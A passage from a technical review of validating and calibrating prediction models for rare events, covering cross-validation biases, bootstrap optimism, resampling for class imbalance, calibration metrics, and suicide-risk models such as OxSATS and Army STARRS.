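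Geroldinger and colleagues illustrate this with one feature and 20 cases, 5 of which they randomly labelled as events. Because the labels are random, the feature cannot predict them and the correct AUC is 0.5. Leaving out an event leaves 4 events among the other 19 cases (21%), while leaving out a non-event leaves 5 (26%). With an uninformative feature, a model predicts roughly the training event rate for everyone, so it tends to give each event a risk near 21% and each non-event a risk near 26%, which ranks the events below the non-events.

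In this example, leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.17 for logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method. It gave an AUC of exactly 0 for ridge regression, which shrinks the feature weights towards zero. Shrinkage makes the bias worse because it brings every prediction closer to the training event rate, so differences in that rate determine how the predictions are ranked. The bias can also raise the AUC. Montoya Perez and colleagues describe a useless method that predicts the same value for everyone, and a higher value the fewer events there are in the training data. Leave-one-out would give this method a perfect AUC of 1.

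To see how much this matters with more realistic data, Geroldinger and colleagues simulated twelve scenarios that combined data sets of 50 or 100 cases, event rates of 25% or 50%, and strong, weak or no effects of the features. In each scenario they fitted three versions of logistic regression and compared five ways of validating them. Leave-one-out had the largest bias and typical error. In the worst scenario, its AUC for ridge regression was on average 0.274 too low, about four times the bias for the other two versions.

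An error of this size can lead researchers to choose the wrong model. In a real data set of 198 people in Virginia, 29 of whom had diabetes, leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.468 for ridge regression and 0.54 for the other two versions. A researcher relying on these numbers would discard the ridge model as worse than guessing, even though the three models performed about equally under every other validation method.

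All these simulations had few events, but none had a low event rate. A short calculation shows that this bias depends on the number of events. In the toy example, leaving out an event instead of a non-event lowers the log-odds of the training event rate by 0.29. With 103 events among 7,677 people, the drop is only 0.01. If scores are normally distributed and nothing else about the model changes, this shift would reduce an AUC of 0.75 by about 0.002. With 10 events among thousands of cases, the reduction would be about 0.025. A model shrunk almost to a constant is still vulnerable to this bias in large data sets, because even a tiny shift can exceed the differences between people's scores.

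### Leaving out pairs

Leave-pair-out cross-validation removes one event and one non-event, fits the model on the remaining data and checks whether the event gets the higher score. This is repeated for every possible pair, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which it does. The same model scores both members of a pair, and every training set has the same event rate, so the bias from pooling scores across folds disappears. Each model also trains on nearly all the data.

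The drawback is the number of fits, which equals the number of events times the number of non-events. With 103 events and 7,574 non-events, that is 780,122 fits, compared with 7,677 for leave-one-out and 10 for a single run of ten-fold cross-validation. The computation would take about 22 hours at a tenth of a second per fit, or nearly a year and a half at a minute per fit. Researchers could instead fit a random sample of the pairs, which would add a little noise.

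Leave-pair-out also gives no single ranking of the cases, so it cannot show sensitivity or PPV at a threshold. Montoya Perez and colleagues solve this with a tournament that compares every pair of cases, including pairs with the same outcome, and ranks the cases by how many comparisons they win. In tests on samples of 30, the tournament estimated the AUC as reliably as ordinary leave-pair-out. However, it would take more than 29 million model fits for a data set the size of the Army's.

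Geroldinger and colleagues recommend leave-pair-out cross-validation for the AUC, but they also recommend methods that need far less computation, including five-fold cross-validation with averaged AUCs and many repetitions. They used 40 repetitions, which means 200 model fits regardless of the number of cases.

### Bootstrap optimism correction

The bootstrap estimates optimism directly and subtracts it. In the version that the statistician Frank Harrell popularised, researchers draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. They fit the model to this resample and calculate its AUC on both the resample and the original data. The difference estimates optimism. They repeat this perhaps 200 times and subtract the average difference from the AUC of the original model on its own data.

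Suppose the original model has an AUC of 0.80 on the data used to fit it. If the 200 refitted models average 0.84 on their own resamples and 0.78 on the original data, the estimated optimism is 0.06 and the corrected AUC is 0.74.

Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, compared this correction with several forms of cross-validation. They divided large collections of medical records into many small data sets, fitted a model to each one and used all the others to find its true AUC. Fifty of the data sets each had 15 or 16 pregnancies affected by Down syndrome and about 66 unaffected ones, with three predictors. Another 150 each had 25 or 26 emergency caesarean deliveries and about 102 other births, with five predictors. Both groups had about five events per predictor.

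Without correction, the average AUC was 0.915 against a true 0.886 for Down syndrome, and 0.741 against 0.681 for caesareans. Leave-one-out overcorrected and gave AUCs that were too low. Three methods had no detectable bias: the bootstrap, leave-pair-out, and ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times with new random splits. A single run of ten-fold cross-validation was also right on average, but it depended heavily on the luck of the split. Smith and colleagues showed this by running each method 50 times on the same small data set:

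| Method | Range of AUCs, Down syndrome | Standard deviation | Range of AUCs, caesarean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold, one run | 0.805–0.964 | 0.035 | 0.594–0.773 | 0.042 |
| Ten-fold, 20 repetitions | 0.869–0.901 | 0.008 | 0.669–0.707 | 0.009 |
| Bootstrap | 0.876–0.893 | 0.004 | 0.686–0.700 | 0.004 |

Two honest researchers with identical caesarean data could therefore report AUCs of 0.59 and 0.77. Repeating the cross-validation takes little computation and removes this source of variation, but it does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 25 events. The narrow ranges in the last two rows are therefore not confidence intervals.

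In simulations by Smith and colleagues, the bootstrap overestimated the AUC with five or fewer events per predictor, particularly when the true AUC was 0.71 or lower. Cross-validation tended to underestimate it there, but by less. With ten or more events per predictor, the two methods generally gave similar estimates. The bootstrap still had the lower mean squared error in the smallest data sets because its estimates varied less from sample to sample.

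Park and Lee prove that the bootstrap can remain optimistic even as the data grow. Their theorem assumes normally distributed predictors and an outcome that follows a logistic model. It covers ordinary logistic regression without shrinkage or predictor selection, and requires the ratio of predictors to cases to approach a fixed value above zero as both increase. That ratio must also be low enough for the refitted models to exist, because with too many predictors, some combination of them separates events from non-events perfectly and the model cannot be fitted. Under these conditions, the corrected AUC converges to a value that can differ from the true AUC, however many resamples researchers draw.

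The bias arises because a resample contains only about 63% of the original people, so the refitted model has more predictors per distinct person than the original model. The original data are also a poor substitute for new cases, because data from the same 63% of people were also used to fit the model being tested.

Park and Lee give a simple formula that applies when events are as common as non-events, the predictors carry almost no information, and the ratio of predictors to cases, κ, is small. The uncorrected AUC is then too high by about √(κ/π), and the bootstrap correction leaves 29.3% (1 − 1/√2) of this excess. With 50 useless predictors and 1,000 cases, κ is 0.05, so the uncorrected AUC would be about 0.63 and the corrected AUC about 0.54, while the true AUC is 0.50.

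They also calculated the bias for 48 combinations of event rate (5% to 40%), signal strength and κ (0.02 to 0.2). The refitted models exist in 38 of these, and the corrected AUC was too high in all 38, by as much as 0.101. Simulations agreed closely with the theory. With a weak signal and κ at 0.1, the average bias was 0.046 with both 1,000 and 2,000 cases. In the same simulations, ten-fold cross-validation underestimated the AUC by only 0.003 to 0.004.

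Confidence intervals are less reliable than the estimates themselves. One common method builds an interval from the spread of AUCs across the resamples and shifts it down by the estimated optimism. Park and Lee prove that the probability that such an interval contains the true AUC can fall to zero as the sample grows, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. In their simulations, these 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUC at most 5% of the time.

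Real predictors are not normally distributed, so Park and Lee also tested the bootstrap with 34 predictors from the records of 9,105 patients, about a quarter of whom died in hospital. With samples of 1,700 patients, or roughly 13 deaths per predictor, the corrected AUC was too high by only 0.001. It was 0.017 too high with 340 patients and 0.076 too high with 170, or just over one death per predictor. At that smallest size, nearly half of the refits failed.

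These results support Smith and colleagues' rule of thumb that the bootstrap is a good choice with about ten or more events per predictor, and that repeated cross-validation is safer with fewer. None of the simulations had an event rate as low as 1%, so applying the rule to very rare harms is an extrapolation.

### Choosing predictors before cross-validation

Cross-validation removes optimism only if the held-out cases play no part in building the model. Researchers often break this rule without noticing, by using all the data to choose the most promising predictors and then cross-validating a model that uses only those.

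An example with pure noise shows how much damage this can do. The data cover 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the event, and 1,000 features that are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. For each feature, the difference in mean between people with and without the event has a standard error of about 0.32. The largest of the 1,000 differences, in either direction, will typically be about 3.4 standard errors, or 1.08. With normally distributed values, a feature whose means differ by 1.08 has an AUC of Φ(1.08 ÷ √2), or about 0.78.

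A researcher who picks this feature and then runs cross-validation will also get an AUC of about 0.78. The researcher chose the feature because it separates these 10 people from the rest, so it does so in every fold. On new people its AUC is 0.5. With 100 events among 10,000 people, the same search would give only about 0.60, so this mistake inflates the AUC much more when events are few.

*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* shows the same effect in an experiment on 50 cases of random noise, split evenly between two classes. When the 10 features that differed most between the classes were chosen using all 50 cases, those features also differed more between the classes in the 20% of cases held out for validation. The effect grew with the number of features to choose from and did not appear when the features were chosen using only the training cases.

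In real data, the inflation ranges from trivial to serious. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* examined ten data sets in radiomics, which extracts large numbers of features from medical scans. Selecting features before splitting the data into folds raised the best model's AUC by 0.02 to 0.149 across the ten data sets. *Smoking-Stratified Signal Decomposition and Feature Selection for Never-Smoker Cancer Classification* reports a smaller difference, with an AUC of 0.910 when features were selected before the split and 0.901 when they were selected inside the folds. Of the 19 blood chemicals in that model, 11 were chosen in every fold, which suggests that the signals were strong enough to find without the held-out cases.

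Leakage matters less when it comes from steps that do not use the outcomes. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested several kinds of leakage across 2,047 data sets. Rescaling features with all the data, before splitting, left the AUC of logistic regression unchanged to three decimal places, while selection that used the held-out outcomes persistently inflated the AUC. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) also found little effect from rescaling, but effects of up to 0.05 from early feature selection and up to 0.10 from replacing each category with its average outcome.

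The remedy is to treat predictor selection as part of the model. In each round of cross-validation, researchers select the predictors again using only the training folds, and the selection may differ between rounds. The resulting AUC measures the performance of the whole procedure, including the effect of poor selections. The bootstrap likewise requires a new selection in every resample.

### Splitting one person's records

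Random folds also fail when one person contributes several records. If a soldier fills in three surveys and later attempts suicide, two of the surveys may land in the training folds and one in the test fold. A flexible model can then recognise the soldier from a combination of age, height and home town, and assign a high risk without having learned anything about suicide. When only 20 people account for all the event records, the model can achieve an excellent AUC by memorising those 20.

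Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all of a person's records together. The right group depends on what will be new when people use the model. Researchers should group by soldier to predict for new soldiers, and by brigade to predict for new brigades. To forecast how an AI model will handle new queries, they should put all the replies to a query and its near-copies in the same fold.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, stress that repeating cross-validation cannot correct a wrong grouping of the data. Repeating a faulty split many times gives a stable estimate of the wrong quantity, such as the model's performance on people already in its training data.

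### Reporting the best of many models

Researchers usually try several algorithms and settings, cross-validate each and keep the best. The winner's AUC is then too high, because chance partly determines which model wins. With 30 events and a true AUC of 0.75, the standard error of a measured AUC is about 0.052. If 20 equally good models had independent errors of this size, the highest measured AUC would be about 0.10 too high on average. In practice the errors are correlated, because all the models are tested on the same cases. With a correlation of 0.8, the excess would still be about 0.04.

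Simulations in *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* also showed that using one round of cross-validation both to tune a model and to estimate its AUC made the estimate too high, especially with weak signals or small samples. Adding an outer five-fold loop brought the estimate closer to the AUC on separate test data.

In nested cross-validation, researchers set aside each outer fold in turn and run a complete cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the best settings. They then refit the model with those settings on all the remaining data and score it on the outer fold, which has had no influence on the choice of settings. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, this takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 fits. Bates and colleagues use the same name for their method of widening confidence intervals, which has a different purpose.

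Nested cross-validation is difficult when there are few events. With 30 events and five folds at each level, each outer training set has 24 events, and the inner models train on about 19 and are compared on about 5. The choice of settings is then close to random. The outer folds still give a fair estimate of the resulting performance, but they cannot improve the choice. Trying fewer models, or fixing the settings in advance, may improve the final model more than a longer search.

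### How many events flexible models need

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, and neural networks can find patterns that logistic regression misses, such as a risk factor that matters only for young soldiers, but they can also more easily fit noise. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) enlarged three real groups of patients by copying them, generated new outcomes from known models, and fitted each technique to larger and larger samples. Logistic regression reached a stable AUC with about 20 to 50 events per predictor. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (another flexible technique) still had unstable results and high optimism with more than 200 events per predictor.

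In the group with the lowest event rate, 7.6%, logistic regression typically needed 14 to 28 events per predictor to bring its optimism below 0.01. The three flexible techniques never reached that target, even with all 729 events. A random forest's optimism is large by construction because the forest can almost memorise its training data, so its AUC on those data is nearly always too high. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that forests performed about as well as logistic regression on new cases, so their high optimism is a strong reason to validate them carefully but a weaker reason to avoid them.

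Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, used a stricter test: they simulated outcomes from two large heart disease data sets and measured how far each model's predicted risks were from the true ones. In one data set, 6.3% of patients died in hospital. For logistic regression with ten predictors, a standard formula gave 4,225 patients, or about 27 deaths per predictor, as the sample needed to get within one percentage point of the true risks on average, and logistic regression met that target. Boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, needed about 15,000 patients, even when the true risks came from a boosting model. With that many patients, random forests were still off by more than five percentage points when the true risks came from a random forest.

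The software may partly explain why the forests performed poorly. It calculated each risk as the share of trees that voted for death, and for most patients no tree did, so the predicted risk was zero. Forests that average probabilities instead of votes might do better. But boosting does not have this problem, and it still needed two to three times as much data as the formula calculated, or more for the strictest targets.

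By these figures, datasets on rare harms can seldom support complicated models. At 20 events per predictor, 103 events support about five predictors in a logistic regression. The count should include every predictor the researchers considered, including any they later dropped. At an event rate of 1 in 1,000, ten predictors would require 200 events, or 200,000 cases. Shrinkage methods such as ridge regression can relax these requirements somewhat because they limit how closely a model can fit noise.

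### What internal validation cannot reveal

Ordinary cross-validation and the bootstrap draw training and test cases from the same pool, so the two sets differ only by chance. Later users will apply the model to cases that differ in other ways. If fighting intensifies after the study, the suicide rate may rise, but every fold will still reflect the old rate. People with the same recorded features may also face different risks at a hospital with sicker patients or different treatments.

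Measurements also change, for example when a laboratory replaces its equipment or an AI developer replaces the grader that decides which replies count as misbehaviour. An error shared by every record is especially hard to detect. If a hospital consistently fails to record a certain complication, a model can predict that complication badly even if it predicts the hospital's records very well.

Using a model can change the data. Soldiers may answer a confidential research survey frankly but conceal the same problems once they know their answers affect whether they deploy. If commanders get help for the soldiers the model flags and the help works, some of the predicted suicide attempts will not happen, and those predictions will look like false alarms.

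Researchers can test for some of these changes by holding out a whole hospital or the most recent year, if their data contain the change. Few data sets contain enough variety for a precise test. With three brigades and 103 events, holding out each brigade in turn would give three AUCs, each based on about 34 events, with a standard error of about 0.05. Differences of 0.1 between brigades could easily be due to chance. Because all three brigades went to the same war in the same year, this test also couldn't show how well the model would predict in a different war or year.

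## Formulas and simulations about calibration when events are rare

If the event rate changes after a model is developed, the model's probabilities will be wrong, even if it ranks cases as well as before. Cross-validation cannot detect this error, but a simple formula can often correct it once the new rate is known. Other calibration errors are harder to find because, when events are rare, researchers have little data to check whether a predicted risk of 2% is right.

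### Levels of calibration and the recalibration model

The four levels of calibration form a hierarchy. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* explains that a model that meets one level also meets every level below it. The reverse does not hold, so each level below the top can miss some kind of error:

| Level | Requirement | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | High risks that are too high and low risks that are too low, which cancel out |
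| Weak | The recalibration model below has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 | A calibration curve that bends |
| Moderate | The predictions are right on average at every level of predicted risk | Two groups with the same predicted risk but different true risks |
| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every pattern of features | None that the recorded features could reveal |

The logistic recalibration model compares predictions with outcomes in new cases:

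log-odds of the event = a + b × predicted log-odds

Researchers fit it twice, as *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) describes. They first fix b at 1 and estimate the intercept, a. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average, and a positive one means they are too low. For rare events, eᵃ is close to the ratio of observed to expected events, so an intercept of −0.69 means the model predicts about twice as many events as occur.

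They then estimate a and b together, where b is the slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and a predicted risk of 1% is correct, then a case with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of about 3.2%, and one with a predicted risk of 0.1% has a true risk of about 0.32%.

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of events against the predicted risk, usually by grouping cases with similar predictions or by smoothing. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model on patients with iron deficiency anaemia. The model's calibration curve showed that predictions were accurate up to about 17%, but only about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% had cancer. About 92% of patients had predicted risks below 17.5%, so the error affected few people.

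The shape of a calibration curve depends partly on the choice of groups or smoothing. *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* describes a check that needs neither. Researchers sort the cases by predicted risk and keep a running total of each outcome (1 or 0) minus its predicted risk. If the model is calibrated, the total stays close to zero throughout.

A model with a perfect calibration curve can still be wrong about particular people. Suppose it gives a 1% risk to two equally large groups of soldiers, one with a true risk of 0.5% and the other with 1.5%. The prediction matches the average risk across both groups but is wrong for every soldier in them. Checking strong calibration would require enough events for each pattern of features, and ten yes-or-no features already make 1,024 patterns.

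### When the event rate changes

A new event rate can make predicted probabilities wrong without changing the ranking. By Bayes' rule, a case's odds of an event equal the odds implied by the event rate times the likelihood ratio of the case's features, just as the odds after a flag depend on the flag's likelihood ratio. If the features are distributed as before among events and among non-events, these ratios stay the same. A new event rate then multiplies every case's odds by the same factor, which preserves the ranking.

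On the log-odds scale, the correction is a constant. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give it as:

corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds − ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the event rate in the population and ȳ is the event rate in the training data.

Suppose an event affects 1 in 1,000 cases, and a researcher trains a model on all the events and an equal number of randomly chosen non-events. The training event rate is then 50%, so the model gives a 50% risk to a typical case, meaning one whose features are equally common among events and non-events. Its true risk is 0.1%. The formula subtracts ln(999), or about 6.9, from every predicted log-odds:

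| Risk from the balanced model | Likelihood ratio | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 50% |

King and Zeng developed their method to study wars. Their data had 303,814 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 of them. They recommend collecting all the events and perhaps two to five times as many non-events, then applying the correction. This can save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection and loses little precision, because most of the information comes from the events.

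They also found that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples. In a simple case with one predictor of known weight, the fitted intercept is too low by roughly 0.5 divided by the number of events. With 10 events, this lowers the predicted odds by about 5%, a far smaller error than the 999-fold error from uncorrected balancing.

The formula assumes that only the event rate has changed. A hospital's death rate may instead rise because it admits older patients. If the model already gives the right risk at each age, its average prediction will rise too, and the correction would make its predictions too high.

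### Class-imbalance correction

Many researchers deliberately train models on data in which events and non-events are equally common, a practice called class-imbalance correction. They do this because a model of an event with a 1% rate seldom predicts a risk above 50%, so it flags almost nobody at the default threshold of 50%. Random undersampling balances the data by discarding non-events, and random oversampling does so by repeating events. SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) creates artificial events by choosing points between similar real ones.

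Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested all three methods with logistic regression in 24 simulated scenarios, each repeated 2,000 times. The training sets had 2,500 or 5,000 cases, 3 to 24 predictors and event rates of 1%, 10% or 30%. They checked each model on 100,000 new cases. None of the methods raised the median AUC in any scenario, and undersampling often lowered it.

Balancing harmed calibration about as much as the event-rate formula predicts. By that formula, the intercept should be about −4.6 at a 1% event rate, −2.2 at 10% and −0.8 at 30%. The median intercepts in the simulations were −4.5 or lower, −2.1 or lower and −0.7 or lower, respectively. Re-estimating the intercept on the original data brought nearly all the medians back to about zero. SMOTE also pushed slopes below 1, which changing the intercept cannot correct.

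Lowering the threshold gave the same benefit as balancing the data, but only balancing made the probabilities wrong. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also built models of ovarian cancer from 3,369 patients, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. Without balancing, the standard model detected 31% of cancers at a 50% threshold. Balancing the data, or lowering the threshold to the event rate, raised sensitivity to 69–75%, with specificity between 74% and 78%.

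Later studies extended these results to machine learning. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025) found that balancing made models overestimate risks and that recalibration could not always correct this. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

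One of these models predicted undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of participants. Random oversampling and undersampling left its AUC at 0.83 but lowered its intercept from −0.20 to −3.27 and −3.42, respectively. The formula gives a shift of −3.2. With SMOTE the intercept was only −1.81, so subtracting 3.2 would have made the predicted risks about four times too low. Liu (2026) explains in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that the formula fails for SMOTE because artificial events also change the distribution of features among events.

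Liu nevertheless defends SMOTE. Across five data sets, it raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867 and caused only a small calibration error, which recalibration removed. But after recalibration the AUC was 0.848, slightly lower than without SMOTE, partly because recalibration took 30% of the training data. Four of the five data sets also had event rates of 24% or more. The fifth had 34 events among 2,417 cases, where undersampling left only about 50 cases for training and greatly inflated the predicted risks.

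The evidence for balancing is better with weaker algorithms. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2019 benchmark by Kovács that covered 104 data sets. SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. The benchmark did not include strong methods such as gradient boosting, or a tuned threshold. In Intharah and colleagues' own comparison, SMOTE did not improve the AUC of random forests or gradient boosting. It lowered the AUC of TabPFN-3.5, a recent model pre-trained on artificial tables, by a median of 0.017.

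Balancing can still help a weak algorithm, and in one of Andersen and colleagues' ten data sets, undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But researchers who need probabilities should start with the original data and choose a suitable threshold. When they sample non-events to save money, as King and Zeng advise, they should keep several per event and correct the log-odds afterwards.

### Why tiny errors can be misleading

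Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, usually ten of equal width from 0 to 100%, and find the difference between the average prediction and the observed event rate in each. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed rate − average prediction|

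Suppose an event affects 19 in 100,000 cases and a model predicts zero risk for every case. All the cases fall into the first bin, where the average prediction is 0 and the observed rate is 0.00019, so the ECE is only 0.00019. The Brier score is also 0.00019, because 19 of the 100,000 squared errors equal 1 and the rest equal 0.

The next table compares this forecast with three others in a very large sample. The last row is for a calibrated model with normally distributed log-odds.

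| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Observed ÷ expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for everyone | 0.00019 | 0.00019000 | Infinite |
| Twice the event rate for everyone | 0.00019 | 0.00019000 | 0.5 |
| The event rate for everyone | 0 | 0.00018996 | 1 |
| Calibrated model with an AUC of 0.80 | about 0 | 0.00018985 | 1 |

The useful model's Brier score is less than 0.1% better than that of the forecast that ignores the danger. The ECE is the same whether a model forecasts no events or twice as many as occur. When every prediction is below 10%, the ECE measures only mean calibration, so even a model that ranks people in reverse order can have an ECE of zero.

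Putting equal numbers of people in each bin spreads the predictions across the bins but makes the observed event rates noisier. Suppose 10,000 people each have a true risk of 0.1% and are divided into ten bins of 1,000. The average bin contains one event, but many contain none and some contain two or three. Even a forecast of exactly 0.1% for everyone then has an expected ECE of about 0.0007, not far below the 0.001 for a forecast of zero.

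Splitting the Brier score by outcome can mislead in a different way. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise an earlier claim, based on lower Brier scores among people who have the event, that undersampling improves the probabilities for that group. Raising everyone's predicted risk also lowers those scores, because it moves the group's predictions closer to 1.

Real models can also have a small Brier score but bad calibration. Andersen and colleagues retrained a random forest to predict low blood sugar in intensive care, where 1.85% of measurements were low. Without balancing, its Brier score was 0.016 but its calibration slope was 0.11, so its predicted risks were far too extreme. Predicting the event rate for every measurement would have given a Brier score of about 0.018.

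For rare events, researchers should instead report the ratio of observed to expected events, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope, each with a confidence interval. They should also draw the calibration curve over the range that contains most predictions, because a plot from 0 to 100% squeezes nearly all the cases into one corner. If they report a Brier score, they should compare it with the score from predicting the event rate for everyone. The blood sugar model's score was only about 12% better than this baseline.

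### How many events a calibration curve needs

The number of events limits the precision of calibration measures, as it does for the AUC. The 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected events extends from the estimate divided by e^(1.96 ÷ √events) to the estimate multiplied by the same factor. With 100 events, the interval extends roughly 20% either side of the estimate. With 10 events, it extends from little more than half the estimate to nearly twice the estimate.

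Researchers have often aimed for at least 100 events when validating a model. Newer methods calculate the sample size needed for a chosen level of precision. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, calculated that about 97 suicides among 16,130 patients would give 95% intervals of 0.80 to 1.20 for both the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope, if the true values were 1.

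A full calibration curve needs more events than these summaries do, and a common rule of thumb is at least 200 events and 200 non-events. The events are also spread unevenly along the curve. If a calibrated model has an AUC of 0.75 and normally distributed log-odds, the tenth of cases with the highest predicted risks contains about 37% of the events, and the lowest tenth contains about 1%. With 200 events, about 74 would fall in the top tenth and two or three in the bottom tenth. The curve can show whether the highest predicted risks are roughly right, but it provides little evidence about the lowest ones.

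### How much individual risks change between refits

Even when a model is well calibrated on average, another sample from the same population could have given a particular person a very different risk. A rough calculation shows how different. Take a logistic regression with p independent, normally distributed predictors, fitted to E rare events. Averaged over people, the variance of the predicted log-odds between samples is approximately:

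variance ≈ (1 + p + s²) ÷ E

An AUC of 0.75 requires an s² of 0.91, where s is, as before, the standard deviation of the true log-odds across people. With ten predictors and 103 events, the number in the Army survey, the variance of a typical person's predicted log-odds is about 0.116 and the standard error is 0.34. If that person's true risk is 1%, 95% of models fitted to this much data would predict between about 0.5% and 2%. With 1,000 events, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

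This instability barely affects the AUC. In the example with 103 events, random error in the weights lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.74, because errors for different people largely cancel out across the ranking. The expected calibration slope is about 0.90. An army could therefore have two models with almost the same AUC whose predicted risks for the same soldier differ by a factor of two.

Selecting predictors or tuning the model adds further variation. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), which used wildfire prediction as an example, found that even a random forest's average predicted risk changed substantially with its settings. The event-rate formula also failed for a type of random forest that balances the classes for each tree. Researchers can measure instability directly by repeating the whole procedure on many bootstrap resamples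 and comparing each person's predicted risks.

### OxSATS: predicting suicide after self-harm

The Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool for Self-harm (OxSATS) is a rare-event model whose developers checked its calibration carefully. It estimates the risk of suicide within 6 or 12 months of treatment for self-harm. Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues (2023, *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*) built it from Swedish national registers covering 53,172 people who received care for self-harm between 2008 and 2012.

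Fazel and colleagues divided the people by region instead of at random. The development sample contained 37,523 people, 391 of whom died by suicide within 12 months, and the external sample contained 15,649, of whom 178 did. The final model has 11 predictors, including age, sex, recent psychiatric disorder and the method of self-harm. They chose some predictors in advance and selected others from the data, then shrank all the weights to reduce overfitting.

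The AUC was 0.76 after a bootstrap correction for optimism. The median predicted risk of suicide within 12 months was 0.8%, and half of people had predicted risks between 0.4% and 1.6%. Fazel and colleagues had planned to call people high-risk at 5% or above, but so few reached this threshold that they preferred 1%.

In the external sample, the AUC was 0.77 and the ratio of observed to expected suicides was 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 1.06. The calibration slope was 0.86 (0.69 to 1.03). These results are consistent with good calibration, but also with predicted risks about a quarter too high. At the 1% threshold, the model detected 82% of suicides by flagging about 46% of people, and its PPV was about 2%.

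This was a fairly easy external test, because both samples came from the same country, years and registers. Lagerberg and colleagues then applied OxSATS to 16,130 people treated for self-harm at a hospital in Oxford, 106 of whom died by suicide within 12 months. The AUC fell only to 0.73, but the ratio of observed to expected suicides was 0.57 (0.47 to 0.69), so the model predicted about 1.75 times as many suicides as occurred.

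The lower event rate probably explains most of this error. The rate was 0.66% in Oxford and 1.04% in the Swedish development sample, and that difference alone would give a ratio of about 0.63. The features also differed. Oxford had no data on recent psychiatric medication, so Lagerberg and colleagues used the Swedish average for every patient. Hospital staff admitted 79% of the Oxford patients overnight, compared with 45% in Sweden, and overnight admission raises the model's predicted risk.

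Lagerberg and colleagues recalibrated the model, which brought the ratio to 1.00. This match was expected because they recalibrated and checked the model on the same 106 suicides, so it does not show how accurate the new risks would be for later patients. Recalibration also lowered the predicted risks, so a patient exactly at the 1% threshold in the Swedish version would now fall below it. Lagerberg and colleagues therefore advise health services to reconsider the threshold before using the recalibrated model.

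## Cohort studies of soldiers measured before deployment

Researchers can measure thousands of soldiers at about the same time before a brigade leaves for a war, then follow them through a dangerous year. Much of the evidence on predicting harm from these measurements comes from the Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS), which surveyed three US brigades shortly before they went to Afghanistan. The models in these studies mostly have AUCs between 0.7 and 0.9. The share of flagged soldiers who come to harm varies far more, from about 4% to 55%, mainly because some harms are much more common than others.

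### The Army STARRS suicide-attempt model

Of the 9,949 soldiers present for duty in the three brigades, 8,558 completed the survey and let researchers link their answers to Army records. Zuromski and colleagues followed 7,677 of those who then deployed, and 103 of them attempted suicide.

The baseline survey covered 11 areas, including childhood adversity, personality, brain injuries and recent mental health treatment. With so few events, the team could not put every measure into one model, so they chose predictors in three steps:

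1. They tested each measure on its own for an association with later suicide attempts.
2. Within each area, they put the measures that passed into a penalised regression, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors.
3. They put the significant predictors from all the areas into an elastic net, a penalised regression that can shrink a weight to zero and so drop the predictor. It kept 24.

Army records contained many more variables. The team combined 27 of them into a single risk score, using an earlier Army-wide model of suicide. Soldiers with higher scores were more likely to attempt suicide, but the score added nothing once the survey answers were in the model.

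Logistic regression with the 24 survey predictors had a cross-validated AUC of 0.75. Only six of the predictors were individually significant, and a model with just those six had an AUC of 0.73. The team also tried Super Learner, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of several algorithms, including random forests and boosting. Super Learner can detect combinations of risk factors that logistic regression misses, but its AUC was only 0.77. The elastic nets and Super Learner concentrated risk to a similar degree:

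| Soldiers flagged | Share of all attempts | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% (about 384) | 21–23% | 5.3–5.7% |
| Top 10% (about 768) | 34–40% | 4.4–5.1% |

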